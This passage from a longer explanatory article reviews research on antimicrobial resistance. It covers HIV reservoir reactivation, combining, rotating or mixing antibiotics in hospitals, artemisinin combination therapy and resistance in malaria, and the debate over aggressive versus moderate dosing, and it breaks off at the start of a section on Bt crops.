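Both steps have proved difficult. In McMyn and colleagues' samples, a powerful laboratory stimulus produced infectious virus from only about one cell for every 50 that carried an apparently intact provirus. Activating a patient's whole immune system that strongly would be unsafe, so a drug for general use has to be more selective. Waking a provirus also does not necessarily kill the cell. RIVER, a British trial of 60 people published in 2020, tested adding a vaccine and vorinostat, a cancer drug that can activate latent HIV, to standard treatment.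 The reservoir was no smaller than in people on standard treatment alone.

More recent work aims to reactivate the virus without activating the rest of the immune system. In 2025, researchers in Melbourne used tiny fat particles to carry genetic instructions for Tat, an HIV protein that switches on the provirus, into resting T cells. The method activated the virus in cells from people with HIV, but only in the laboratory. The cells would still have to die for the reservoir to shrink.

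The opposite approach, "block and lock", is to silence proviruses so thoroughly that they stay dormant after treatment stops. Some silencing appears to happen naturally. McMyn and colleagues cite studies in which the intact proviruses that remained after decades of treatment tended to lie in inactive regions of the chromosomes. Yet their own long-treated patients had about as many cells that could release infectious virus as people treated for a few years. A drug would have to silence proviruses much more effectively than this natural process does, and its effect would have to pass to both daughter cells whenever an infected cell divided.

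## Hospital bacteria: combining, rotating or dividing antibiotics

Doctors give several drugs to every patient with tuberculosis or HIV, but they often treat hospital-acquired bacterial infections with just one. Choosing that drug is difficult partly because a patient who develops pneumonia in intensive care needs antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. Doctors have to choose the first drug without that information, which is called empirical treatment. Hospital bacteria also spread from patient to patient, so one patient's treatment affects the resistance that others on the ward will face.

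A ward with two suitable drugs, A and B, can give every patient both (combination), switch all patients from one to the other every few weeks (rotation, or "cycling" in hospital studies), or give A to half the patients and B to the rest (a mosaic, or "mixing").

### What the models predict

Most models of these strategies sort patients into five groups: uninfected, infected with susceptible bacteria, and infected with bacteria that resist drug A, drug B or both. Equations describe how patients move between groups as they arrive, infect one another, recover and leave, and as their bacteria develop resistance.

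*Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* explains why the first models favoured mosaics over rotation. Suppose 40 patients carry bacteria resistant to one of two drugs, A or B. In a mosaic, each patient has an even chance of receiving the wrong drug, so treatment fails in about 20 of them, whichever resistance is more common. Under rotation, A-resistant bacteria spread while the ward uses A. If they come to infect 30 of the 40 patients, A fails in those 30. Switching to B cuts the failures to 10, but B-resistant bacteria then start to spread. A ward that switches slowly therefore spends most of its time using the drug its bacteria have adapted to.

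Combination gives all 40 patients a drug that works, and fails only against bacteria resistant to both drugs. Tepekule, Uecker and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling antibiotic treatment in hospitals*, compared the strategies under 500,000 randomly chosen sets of infection rates, fitness costs and other conditions. Over a simulated year, combination prevented the most infections in 57% of cases, often by a wide margin. When another strategy won, it was usually only slightly better than the runner-up. The model left out any benefit from combination curing patients faster, but the 57% depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their values. Combination tended to fail when double resistance arose in treated patients at a tenth or more of the rate of single resistance. Double resistance should be far rarer than that if it requires two independent mutations.

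*Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited* (Uecker and Bonhoeffer, 2021) reviews more than 20 years of models of these strategies. The models tend to rank combination first, then mosaics, then rotation, but the order can depend on what the modeller measures. In one example, combination left the most patients uninfected during the first year, but doubly resistant bacteria also reached a tenth of all patients soonest under combination and latest under rotation. Combination removes the singly resistant strains that would otherwise compete with doubly resistant ones for patients. Uecker and Bonhoeffer generally prefer to judge a strategy by how many patients it cures, since a hospital could avoid selecting for resistance altogether by treating nobody.

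### A laboratory epidemic

In *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*, Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021) tested these predictions on an artificial epidemic. Each small well in a plastic plate represented a hospital patient, who was uninfected if the well held only broth and infected if it contained *E. coli*. The researchers tested each strategy on four replicate wards of 94 patients each. The bacteria had a faulty DNA repair gene that made them mutate about 100 times faster than normal, so that resistance would appear in populations of only about ten million.

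Every day, a robot transferred a little of each culture to a fresh plate containing that day's antibiotics. It replaced a fifth of the patients with new arrivals and used 30% of the wells to infect others. The drugs were streptomycin and nalidixic acid, each at twice its minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC). Rotation wards switched drugs every two days, and mosaic wards gave each patient one of the two drugs, chosen at random every day. Other wards used only one drug or none.

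In the main experiment, 85% of new patients carried susceptible bacteria and the rest were uninfected. Over 40 days, combination cleared the infections and kept resistance lowest. Rotation and the mosaic performed about equally, and both did better than either drug alone. Combination also did best when 22% of new patients carried singly resistant bacteria. But when another 5% arrived with doubly resistant bacteria, it did no better than rotation or the mosaic, and double resistance became common under every strategy.

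One objection is that combination therapy uses twice as much drug. So Angst and colleagues repeated the combination treatment with each drug at the MIC, half the earlier dose, and double resistance still did not appear in five days. At half the MIC, bacteria became resistant to low doses of both drugs.

The main experiment was a less demanding test of combination therapy than it might seem, because double resistance did not take hold under the other strategies either. This surprised the researchers, who knew of a pair of mutations that gives strong resistance to both drugs with little loss of fitness. The bacteria had mostly acquired other mutations in the same two genes, and some of these may be harmful or even lethal together.

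### Plasmids

Angst and colleagues studied only chromosomal mutations, but many hospital bacteria get their resistance from plasmids, which a bacterium can copy into a neighbour through direct contact (conjugation). One plasmid often carries resistance genes for several unrelated antibiotics, so the recipient gains all of those genes in a single event. The multiplication argument depends on a separate event for each antibiotic.

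If each resistance arises by mutation in one bacterium in ten million, the expected number of bacteria in a population of a billion that gain five resistances at once is 10⁹ × (10⁻⁷)⁵, or 10⁻²⁶. If one bacterium in ten million instead receives a plasmid carrying all five genes, the expected number is 100. Plasmids can therefore make double resistance arise as often as single resistance, and combination therapy tended to fail under that condition in simulations by Tepekule and colleagues.

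Such a plasmid also undermines rotation and mosaics. Using any one of the five drugs favours bacteria that carry the plasmid, so resistance to drug A will not necessarily decline while the ward is using drug B.

Combination therapy is more likely to work when the resistance genes are still on separate plasmids. Muetter, Angst and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of treatment strategies on the epidemiological dynamics*, used the same kind of artificial ward to study two plasmids from hospital patients. One protected *E. coli* against ceftazidime and the other against tetracycline. The doses were more than 50 times the MIC, which made new resistance by mutation unlikely. A bacterium could become resistant to both drugs only if both plasmids reached the same patient and then the same cell.

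To create as many such meetings as possible, the researchers ran one experiment in which half of the new patients carried one plasmid and half carried the other. After the first day's transfer, no new cases of double resistance appeared under combination therapy, while the untreated wards had the most. Without antibiotics, both kinds of bacteria flourished and often met in the same patient. Combination therapy reduced these meetings and left fewer live bacteria to exchange plasmids when they did meet. Tetracycline alone was less effective, probably because it stops bacteria from growing without quickly killing them, which leaves more time for conjugation.

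When 5% of new patients already carried both plasmids, double resistance exceeded 40% under every strategy. Combination therapy can therefore delay the first doubly resistant strain but does little to contain one that keeps arriving from outside. Every patient in the experiments was treated, whereas untreated patients in a real hospital could provide a sanctuary where the two plasmids come together.

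### Hospital trials of rotation and mosaics

*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest trial, which took place in eight intensive care units in five European countries. Each unit spent nine months on rotation and nine on a mosaic, in random order. The drugs were cephalosporins, piperacillin–tazobactam and carbapenems. The preferred drug for new infections changed every six weeks under rotation and with each new course of treatment under the mosaic.

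Once a month, staff took swabs from everyone in the unit. They found resistant bacteria in 168 of 745 patients (23%) during rotation and 184 of 853 (22%) during the mosaic. The margin of error was about four percentage points either way, so a large difference between the two strategies is unlikely.

van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, later followed individual patients from seven of the units. Of those who initially tested negative, 7.3% acquired resistant bacteria during rotation and 5.1% during the mosaic. Adjusting for age, length of stay and other factors put the odds 38% lower under the mosaic, a result on the border of statistical significance. Doctors had also tested patients less often during the mosaic, which could have hidden some cases. A study of 969 patients in a single unit, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling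 Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, leaned slightly the other way.

These results agree with those from the artificial wards, where rotation and mosaics also performed about equally. But the European trial was a weak test of both strategies. The three study drugs made up only about 40% of antibiotic use, and doctors used only about twice as much carbapenem in the carbapenem periods as in the others. All three drugs are also β-lactams, and some bacterial enzymes destroy several drugs in that family. Switching between drugs does little to disadvantage bacteria that resist them through the same mechanism.

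The trial had no group on combination therapy or ordinary prescribing. According to *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals*, researchers have regarded a mosaic as the strategy closest to ordinary practice, because doctors on the same ward already choose different drugs. The trial may therefore come close to showing that rotation is no better than usual practice. Before either strategy began, 28% of patients carried resistant bacteria, which might suggest that both helped. *The Effect of Antibiotic‐Cycling Strategy on Antibiotic‐Resistant Bacterial Infections or Colonization* pooled earlier studies and found a similar improvement, but cautioned that other infection-control measures could explain it.

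### Trials of combination

*The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance* (Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 trials that compared more antibiotics with fewer and tested patients for resistance before and after treatment. Of these, 29 trials with 5,054 patients could be pooled. The table shows the odds of acquiring resistant bacteria on more antibiotics divided by the odds on fewer, so values below 1 favour more antibiotics.

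| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 trials | 1.23 | 0.68–2.25 |
| Groups with no antibiotic in common | 4.73 | 2.14–10.42 |
| Groups with at least one in common | 0.55 | 0.28–1.07 |
| Resistance to the shared antibiotics only | 0.39 | 0.18–0.81 |
| *Helicobacter pylori*, a cause of stomach ulcers | 0.14 | 0.03–0.55 |
| *Mycobacterium avium* complex, relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium | 0.18 | 0.06–0.52 |
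| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common hospital bacterium | 3.42 | 1.03–11.43 |

The overall result is compatible with combination more than doubling the odds of resistance or cutting them by about a third. But it pools very different comparisons. If one group takes two old drugs and the other takes a new one, the result may depend mainly on how much resistance to each drug already existed. The fairest test of the multiplication argument is whether adding drug B reduces resistance to drug A, and the trials that measured resistance to drugs given to both groups suggest that it does. However, this measure doesn't count bacteria resistant to drug B, which patients taking both drugs can also acquire.

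Most of the trials were too small to show whether combining antibiotics affects resistance. If 4% of patients acquire resistance on one drug and 2% on two, a trial needs roughly 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 29 pooled trials averaged 174 patients each, counting both groups. Another 13 trials had no cases of acquired resistance in either group, so they contributed nothing to the estimate. These included the only two eligible tuberculosis trials, so the pooled result leaves out tuberculosis, the disease for which combination treatment has the best record.

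Only 9 of the 42 trials explicitly defined resistance as an outcome, and Siedentop and colleagues rated only two as having a low risk of bias. Half of the trials dated from 1995 or earlier. Many did not test the bacteria against every drug that patients received.

Some treatments described as combinations probably contained only one effective drug. Doctors often prescribe two antibiotics in empirical treatment to cover more species of bacteria, so only one may work against the species that the patient has. *Monotherapy versus combination therapy for multidrug-resistant Gram-negative infections* found that, in every case-control study it examined of infections already resistant to many drugs, either the combination contained only one drug that worked against the bacteria in the laboratory or the report did not make clear whether it contained more.

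Other research mainly measures survival, which may not show whether a treatment affects resistance. Ceftazidime–avibactam is a newer treatment for carbapenem-resistant infections. *Ceftazidime–avibactam monotherapy versus combination therapy for carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacterial infections* cites a pooled analysis of 25 studies in which adding another drug did not improve survival. It also cites a rise in the share of bacteria resistant to ceftazidime–avibactam, from 5.6% in 2015–2020 to 13.2% in 2021–2024. Few studies have examined whether a second drug would slow that rise.

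Combination therapy might also do less good here than in tuberculosis because many hospital infections come from bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the patient's gut. Antibiotics act on this whole community, which contains many species and their plasmids. A second drug may help prevent resistance to the first at the site of infection while favouring multiply resistant bacteria in the gut, and those can cause the next infection. A second drug can also do more immediate harm. In the trials that Siedentop and colleagues pooled, patients given more antibiotics had about 60% higher odds of having to change treatment because of side effects.

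### Synergy and antagonism

The effect of a combination also depends on how its drugs interact. Two drugs are synergistic if together they inhibit bacteria more than their separate effects would predict, and antagonistic if they inhibit them less. Synergy kills bacteria faster and leaves fewer of them to mutate, which gives doctors a reason to prefer it, but it can also increase the advantage bacteria gain from becoming resistant.

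Suppose A and B each reduce bacterial growth to 70% of normal. If they act independently, together they reduce it to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The table compares this with three kinds of interaction. A bacterium fully resistant to A grows at 70% of normal in every case, since only B affects it.

| Interaction | Growth of susceptible bacteria under A and B | Growth of A-resistant bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 10% | 70% |
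| None | 49% | 70% |
| Antagonism | 65% | 70% |
| Suppression, an extreme form of antagonism | 80% | 70% |

When the drugs are synergistic, resistance to A removes both A's effect and its boost to B, so the mutant grows seven times as fast as its competitors. When they are antagonistic, the mutant gains very little. In the last row, A partly protects bacteria from B, and a mutant that resists A loses that protection.

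Roy Kishony's group at Harvard demonstrated these effects in *E. coli* in 2007 and 2008. The bacteria adapted faster to synergistic pairs of antibiotics than to antagonistic ones. In another experiment, the group combined ciprofloxacin with doxycycline, which weakens ciprofloxacin's effect. At some concentrations, bacteria susceptible to doxycycline outgrew resistant ones.

These experiments used doses low enough for susceptible bacteria to keep growing, whereas doctors want to stop that growth. At higher doses, the redundancy condition matters more. A synergistic pair fails to meet it if doctors lower both doses until neither drug could control the infection alone. If each drug is still strong enough to do so, the pair's faster killing is an advantage.

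Muetter and colleagues used antagonistic drugs. Ceftazidime alone cleared 97% of susceptible infections and tetracycline alone 73%, while the two together cleared 86%. Combining them still prevented double resistance best, and the researchers expected combination to do even better with drugs that did not interfere with each other. In their wards, killing singly resistant bacteria before they could exchange plasmids mattered more than the growth advantage that Kishony's group had measured.

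### Collateral sensitivity

Resistance to one antibiotic sometimes makes bacteria more sensitive to another, an effect called collateral sensitivity. It is the opposite of cross-resistance, and doctors could use it by giving a patient drugs in sequence. The first drug selects for resistant bacteria, and the second is especially effective against them.

*Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues, 2026) models alternating treatment with two drugs that each only halve the growth of susceptible bacteria. In the model, bacteria resistant to one drug grew at 2.5% of the normal rate under the other. Neither drug alone could eliminate the population, but alternating them often did.

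Each drug had to be used long enough for resistance to it to spread. If the drugs alternated too quickly, susceptible bacteria still dominated at each switch and survived it. With longer intervals, nearly the whole population became resistant to the first drug and therefore vulnerable to the second. Even a few bacteria of other types could prevent elimination. With 95 bacteria resistant to the current drug and 2 susceptible ones, the next switch had about a 55% chance of eliminating the population. Adding one bacterium resistant to both drugs cut this to 26%.

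The simulated populations contained only about 100 bacteria. A real infection may contain billions, so it is far more likely to include some doubly resistant or unaffected bacteria when the drugs are switched. The method also needed strong collateral sensitivity in both directions. The intervals that eliminated the most populations also produced more resistance in those that survived.

A doctor would also have to know in advance how resistance to the first drug will change sensitivity to the second. Bacteria can become resistant to a drug through different mutations, which can have different effects on their sensitivity to other drugs. In 2019, Daniel Nichol and colleagues reported that when replicate populations of *E. coli* evolved resistance to the same antibiotic, some became more sensitive to a second drug and others more resistant to it. A drug sequence based on one laboratory strain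 could therefore select for cross-resistance in some patients. Doctors could reduce this risk by testing each patient's bacteria before every switch, but empirical treatment has to begin before the results are available.

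## Malaria: mismatched drugs and the dispute over high doses

Malaria parasites multiply in red blood cells and pass between people through mosquito bites. According to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026*, they caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. The deadliest species, *Plasmodium falciparum*, evolved resistance to chloroquine, long the standard drug, and then to its replacement, sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine. Doctors now treat malaria with drug combinations, as they do tuberculosis and HIV, but for malaria they deliberately pair a drug that stays in the body for hours with one that stays for days or weeks. Experiments on malaria in mice have been central to a dispute over whether high doses prevent or promote resistance.

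### A fast drug and a slow partner

The standard treatment is an artemisinin combination, usually pills taken over three days. It combines a fast-acting derivative of artemisinin, a compound from the sweet wormwood plant, with a longer-acting partner drug (*Emergence, transmission dynamics and mechanisms of artemisinin partial resistance in malaria parasites*, 2024). One widely used version pairs artemether with lumefantrine.

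Parasites in the blood multiply in cycles of about two days, so a three-day course covers roughly two cycles. Suppose a heavy infection contains a trillion (10¹²) parasites and the artemisinin drug kills 99.99% of them in each cycle. About 10,000 remain after two cycles, and the partner drug has to kill those. If one parasite in a billion is resistant to the partner drug, the chance that any of the 10,000 is resistant is about 1 in 100,000. A patient who took the partner drug alone would start with about 1,000 resistant parasites.

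The partner has to last longer than the artemisinin drug to kill these remaining parasites. The partner's slow decline, or "tail", also protects the patient against new infections for days or weeks. But the artemisinin drug has gone by then, so newly arriving parasites are exposed only to the partner.

Suppose susceptible parasites can start a new infection once the partner drug has fallen to 1 unit in the blood, while a partly resistant variant can do so at 4 units. The level has to halve twice to fall from 4 to 1. If the drug's half-life is four days, then for eight days only the resistant variant can infect the patient. With a half-life of three weeks, this period lasts six weeks. In a place where people receive an infectious bite every month, six weeks would usually include at least one.

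In HIV, hidden monotherapy lets the patient's own virus gain resistances one at a time. The tail of a malaria treatment acts on newly acquired parasites that came from someone else. A new infection reaches the blood with only tens of thousands of parasites, so a new resistance mutation is unlikely, and the tail mainly helps to spread resistance that already exists.

### Resistance in Southeast Asia

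Researchers first identified artemisinin resistance in Southeast Asia more than 15 years ago (Starr, 2026, *Malaria's Drug Resistance Is Becoming Alarmingly Sophisticated, Study Finds*). Shops there had sold artemisinin drugs without a partner drug for years. Scientists call the resistance partial because the drug still clears the parasites, but more slowly. The resistance comes mainly from mutations in the *kelch13* gene and resembles the tolerance of bacteria that survive a short exposure to an antibiotic.

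A patient whose parasites partly resist artemisinin usually recovers if the partner drug works. But if the artemisinin drug in the example above kills only 99% of parasites per cycle, 100 million remain after two cycles instead of 10,000. About one such patient in ten would then have a parasite that also resists the partner. *Temporal trends in artemisinin partial resistance and other antimalarial drug mutations*, a study from Tanzania, describes this as exposing parasites to the partner as monotherapy. It adds that existing resistance to a partner can also speed the spread of artemisinin resistance, as happened with mefloquine in Asia.

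Researchers have reproduced this sequence in mice. In *Experimental Evolution of Resistance to Artemisinin Combination Therapy*, they started with parasites slightly resistant to artesunate, an artemisinin drug, and exposed them to rising doses of artesunate and mefloquine over many generations. The parasites that became resistant to the combination had extra copies of the gene *mdr1*.

Resistance to both drugs eventually made dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine nearly useless in parts of Southeast Asia. *Determinants of dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine treatment failure in Plasmodium falciparum malaria* reports that the combination failed within 42 days in half of 140 patients treated in Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam between 2015 and 2018. *Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance* analysed more than 100,000 parasite samples collected from 1980 to 2023 and found mutations in the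 relevant part of *kelch13* in 52% of samples from eastern Southeast Asia and 35% from the west of the region.

### Resistance in Africa

Chloroquine resistance reached Africa from Asia, but artemisinin resistance seems to have arisen within Africa several times. *Mapping the prevalence of molecular markers of Plasmodium falciparum artemisinin partial resistance* combined 3,806 surveys and traced the rise in resistance to different *kelch13* mutations in Rwanda, in Uganda, and in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Its model estimates that by 2024, 39% of parasites in northern Rwanda and 26% in northern Uganda carried such mutations.

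Figures for whole countries tend to be lower. *Spatio-temporal trends of the prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum antimalarial drug resistance markers* reports the main Rwandan mutation in 18% of 2,845 samples from Rwanda in 2023 and 12% of 1,534 from Tanzania. Resistance is also appearing further south. *Emergence and Spread of Artemisinin-Resistant Malaria in Zambia* describes a new *kelch13* mutation in about half of the samples from two provinces in 2024. IDDO's *How WWARN data helped build a global picture* reports that these mutations are increasing across East and Northeast Africa about as fast as they did early on in Southeast Asia.

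Treatment still works for most African patients. In a large trial in 12 African countries, reported in 2025, artemether–lumefantrine cured at least 94% of the patients who received it. Imperial College London's *Standard malaria treatment still the best, even against resistant strains* describes a 2026 study in Uganda in which intravenous artesunate remained effective against severe malaria caused by resistant parasites.

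Some results have been worse, but *kelch13* mutations do not explain all of them. *Spatio-temporal trends of artemisinin-based combination therapy efficacy from 2010 to 2024* lists cure rates with artemether–lumefantrine of 89% in Uganda in 2019 and 74% in Burkina Faso in 2018. Resistance mutations in *kelch13* have been rare in West Africa, so the Burkina Faso result must have another cause, such as weak partner-drug action or low drug levels in patients.

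Resistance to the partner drugs is harder to monitor because scientists know less about which mutations matter. Starr describes a study of 605 samples collected from 15 Ethiopian districts between 2019 and 2023. The main artemisinin-resistance mutation was present in 10% of the samples with a result, and artemisinin partial resistance reached 48.6% in one district. A genetic pattern linked to reduced sensitivity to lumefantrine was present in 93%. The study tested for genetic markers and did not measure whether treatment was failing.

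The same study found chloroquine-resistance markers in 61% of samples, decades after Ethiopia stopped using chloroquine against *P. falciparum*. Doctors there still use it to treat *Plasmodium vivax*, another malaria parasite common in the same areas, and this may be maintaining the resistance. Parasites with these markers had more than three times the odds of carrying the artemisinin-resistance mutation.

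### Triple combinations

Adding a second long-lasting partner would expose later infections to two drugs after the artemisinin drug has cleared from the body. The partners' concentrations need to fall at similar rates, or one will eventually act alone. *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Malaria* notes that researchers also favour pairs with opposing resistance mechanisms. For example, one variant of *mdr1* makes parasites less sensitive to amodiaquine but more sensitive to lumefantrine, a case of collateral sensitivity.

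Trials show that triple combinations work, but not yet that a third drug slows resistance. MORU's *Development of Triple Artemisinin-based Combination Therapies* (2024), a presentation by the research unit that led the main trials, summarises the results. Where dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine was failing, adding mefloquine made it far more effective. But the triple combination did about as well as artesunate–mefloquine, so the gain may have come from including one partner drug that still worked.

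Adding amodiaquine to artemether–lumefantrine made little difference to cure rates where the original combination already worked. In a trial in five countries, 98% of patients were cured on three drugs and 97% on two. *Triple therapy with artemether–lumefantrine plus amodiaquine versus artemether–lumefantrine alone* (Peto, Tripura and colleagues, 2022) also found similar cure rates among about 300 patients in Cambodia and Vietnam. If two drugs already cure nearly everyone, a trial of this size can't measure how much a third would help against resistance that has yet to evolve.

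The argument for acting early therefore rests on models. MORU cites one in which triple combinations delayed artemisinin resistance and reduced treatment failures over ten years, with more benefit the sooner countries switched. The drawbacks include a higher price than artemether–lumefantrine and more vomiting. In the African trials, amodiaquine also slowed some patients' heartbeats, though not enough to need medical attention.

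Some critics would prefer to rotate the existing two-drug combinations. In *Is triple artemisinin-based combination therapy necessary for uncomplicated malaria?*, van der Pluijm, Peto and colleagues (2022) reply that countries already rotate drugs, but only after resistance appears. In Southeast Asia, changing a national treatment often took several years, even when the old one was failing.

Health agencies have not yet adopted triple therapy as a general policy. WHO (2026) did not list triple combinations among the changes in its September update to the malaria guidelines. One listed change concerned single-dose primaquine, which kills the parasite stages that infect mosquitoes. The drug could help limit resistance by stopping parasites that survive treatment from reaching another person.

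### Several first-line treatments and new drugs

A country could instead use several two-drug combinations at once, giving different patients different partner drugs. The value of this strategy, called a mosaic, depends on the fitness cost of resistance.

Suppose resistance to one partner drug gives a parasite a 20% advantage in patients who take that drug and a 5% disadvantage in everyone else. If all patients take it, resistance rises from 1 in 10,000 parasites to 1 in 10 in about 38 transmissions. If three partner drugs are each given to a third of patients, the average advantage falls to 3.3%, and the same rise takes about 214 transmissions. Three drugs used one after another would last only about 115 transmissions in total. But without the 5% disadvantage, dividing the drugs among patients would work for about 109 transmissions, slightly less than using them in turn.

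A mosaic of artemisinin combinations also does little to protect artemisinin itself, since every patient still receives it. Protecting artemisinin would require treating some patients with other drugs instead.

The most advanced candidate is ganaplacide–lumefantrine, which combines a new type of drug with a once-daily form of lumefantrine. Swiss TPH's *Promising Non-Artemisinin Malaria Drug Succeeds in Phase III Trial* describes the KALUMA trial, in which 1,688 adults and children took either this combination or artemether–lumefantrine. The cure rate was 97.4% with ganaplacide–lumefantrine and 94.0% with artemether–lumefantrine by one method of analysis, and 99.2% and 96.7% by another.

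The new treatment should work against parasites with *kelch13* mutations, but it still relies on lumefantrine. If countries used it alongside artemether–lumefantrine, every patient would receive lumefantrine, and resistance to it would weaken both treatments. Lumefantrine is also the longer-acting drug in both, so parasites from later infections would still be exposed to it alone.

Another trial, using only existing drugs, gave 539 patients a single dose of artesunate, pyronaridine, sulfadoxine and pyrimethamine. Plus News reports that 93% were free of parasites after 28 days, compared with 90% of 442 patients on artemether–lumefantrine. Patients can't stop a single-dose treatment halfway through. But resistance to sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine is common in places, with markers in 43% of the Ethiopian samples, and in those places only two of the four drugs may be effective.

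### The case for hitting hard

How well a combination works also depends on how much of each drug patients take. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, repeated Ehrlich's advice to treat aggressively: "if you use penicillin, use enough". High doses are meant to leave few susceptible parasites that could produce mutants. A dose above the mutant selection window is also meant to kill partly resistant variants before they gain further mutations.

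Artemisinin resistance seems well suited to this approach because it is only partial. A longer course has a similar effect to a higher dose. In the earlier example, 100 million partly resistant parasites remained after two cycles, and treating for a third would reduce them to a million. MORU's summary includes a model of Rwanda's options, among them four- and five-day courses of artemether–lumefantrine.

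Andrew Read, Troy Day, Silvie Huijben and their colleagues accept that high doses reduce new mutations, but they object to using them against infections that already contain parasites no tolerable dose can stop. In an untreated patient, susceptible parasites suppress these resistant parasites by using up red blood cells and provoking an immune response that attacks both kinds. A high dose removes the susceptible parasites and so allows the resistant ones to multiply, an effect called competitive release.

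### Competitive release in mice

Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, tested this with *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a malaria parasite of rodents. In one experiment, they gave each mouse about 10 resistant and a million susceptible parasites. In the other, they imitated a new mutation by adding about 25 resistant parasites when the susceptible ones were near their peak, a ratio of roughly one in a hundred million to one in a billion.

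Each experiment had four groups of 8 or 10 mice. Treatment with the drug pyrimethamine began on the sixth day. The aggressive treatment group received 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight daily for five or seven days. The moderate group received that dose once, the light group received half of it once, and the fourth group received nothing.

Resistant parasites remained almost undetectable in untreated mice and became more common with stronger treatment. The estimated chance of passing resistant parasites to a mosquito was negligible after light treatment and 162 times higher after aggressive treatment. Aggressively treated mice were also the most infectious overall. They were no healthier than lightly treated mice, and in the first experiment many became anaemic again when resistant parasites multiplied.

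The researchers calculated these chances from the number of transmissible parasites in the blood. *Enhanced Transmission of Drug-Resistant Parasites to Mosquitoes following Drug Treatment* (Bell, Huijben and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of transmission to mosquitoes, supports their calculations. It found that susceptible parasites could prevent initially rare resistant ones from reaching mosquitoes, and that drug treatment removed this effect.

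These experiments could not show how often a high dose prevents resistance from arising, because the researchers introduced the resistant parasites. Pyrimethamine also had little effect on those parasites, whereas artemisinin still kills *kelch13* mutants. But competitive release can occur with partial resistance too. In *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential*, mouse malaria parasites that artesunate cleared slowly reached their highest numbers after the strongest treatment.

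The results may not apply to people everywhere. Strains compete only in mixed infections, which are most common where people receive many infectious bites. Where malaria is rare, a patient more often has a single strain, so a resistant parasite caught from someone else may have no susceptible competitors for treatment to remove.

### Why the best dose can be the highest or the lowest

In the formula that Day and Read use for the probability of resistance, 1 − e^(−H), the hazard is

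H = (new mutants that arise during treatment × chance that each one establishes itself) − n·ln(1 − π).

The first part simplifies a sum over the whole treatment. In the second, n is the number of resistant parasites present at the start and π is the chance that each establishes a lasting population. A higher dose produces fewer new mutants but increases π, unless it also suppresses the resistant parasites.

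Suppose 20 new mutants arise at a low dose, each with a 2% chance of establishing itself, and one arises at a high dose, with a 10% chance. The table gives the resulting probability of resistance. In the last row, the high dose also affects resistant parasites and cuts their chance of establishing themselves to 0.1%.

| Situation | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| No resistant parasites at the start | 33% | 10% |
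| Ten resistant parasites at the start | 45% | 68% |
| Ten at the start, and the high dose suppresses them | 45% | 1% |

Because the risk of resistance peaks at intermediate doses, the safest choice is either the lowest dose that works or the highest that patients tolerate. Doctors often choose a dose in between, to be sure of curing the patient without causing side effects, and this may be close to the dose with the highest risk of resistance.

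To show how easily the best dose can change, Day and Read simulated two infections that differed only in how much drug it took to halve the growth of the resistant strain. The highest tolerable dose was best when this took 1.5 times as much drug as for the susceptible strain. When it took twice as much, the lowest effective dose was best, because even the highest tolerable dose no longer suppressed the resistant strain.

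An earlier model by Ankomah and Levin had supported high doses, partly because they counted resistance as having emerged when a single resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read counted it only when resistant microbes became numerous enough to cause symptoms or spread. In their second simulation, high doses produced fewer resistant outbreaks, but those that occurred were much larger.

*Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* explains why laboratory measurements of the mutant selection window can mislead here. The window depends on how fast resistant microbes grow at each dose, and in a patient their growth also depends on the immune response and on how many competitors are present.

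*Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) modelled drugs that themselves increase the mutation rate and found that an intermediate dose gave the best chance of a cure. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017) used a model to compare eliminating susceptible cells with merely containing them. Containment could more than double the time before treatment failed, even when resistance had no fitness cost, but it is not always better because the surviving susceptible cells can keep producing resistant mutants. Cancer researchers have tested a version of containment called adaptive therapy.

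### What doctors would need to know

To choose a dose, doctors would need to know how likely a patient is to have fully resistant parasites already, and whether any tolerable dose can hold them below R = 1. If one can, that dose is best. Otherwise, the best dose depends on how many new mutants arise during treatment and how strongly susceptible parasites suppress them. Day and Read argue that researchers could compare how often resistance emerges at the lowest effective dose and at the highest tolerable one, first in animals and then in patients, without having to measure all of these factors separately.

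Doses at the low end are harder to use safely in malaria patients than in experimental mice. Patients absorb different amounts of a drug and sometimes miss pills or vomit, so a dose that is just sufficient on average will be too low for some. *P. falciparum* can kill a young child within days. A trial would have to show that the lower dose cures patients as reliably as the standard one before its effect on resistance mattered.

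The best dose may also change over the years a drug is in use. When a drug is new, few patients carry resistant parasites, and preventing new mutations matters most. Once resistance is spreading, many patients catch resistant parasites from others, and a high dose cannot prevent a mutation that happened in someone else. Huijben and colleagues point to drug-resistant tuberculosis in Estonia and Cuba, where more than 90% of patients had caught a resistant strain.

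## Insect-resistant Bt crops: high doses with refuges

Farmers also use high doses against insects, but combine them with refuges. This strategy depends on insects having two copies of each gene, one from each parent, whereas bacteria, and malaria parasites in the blood, generally have only one. While a resistance gene is rare, almost every insect that has it also has a susceptible copy. A dose high enough to kill these insects therefore removes most of the resistance genes exposed to it.

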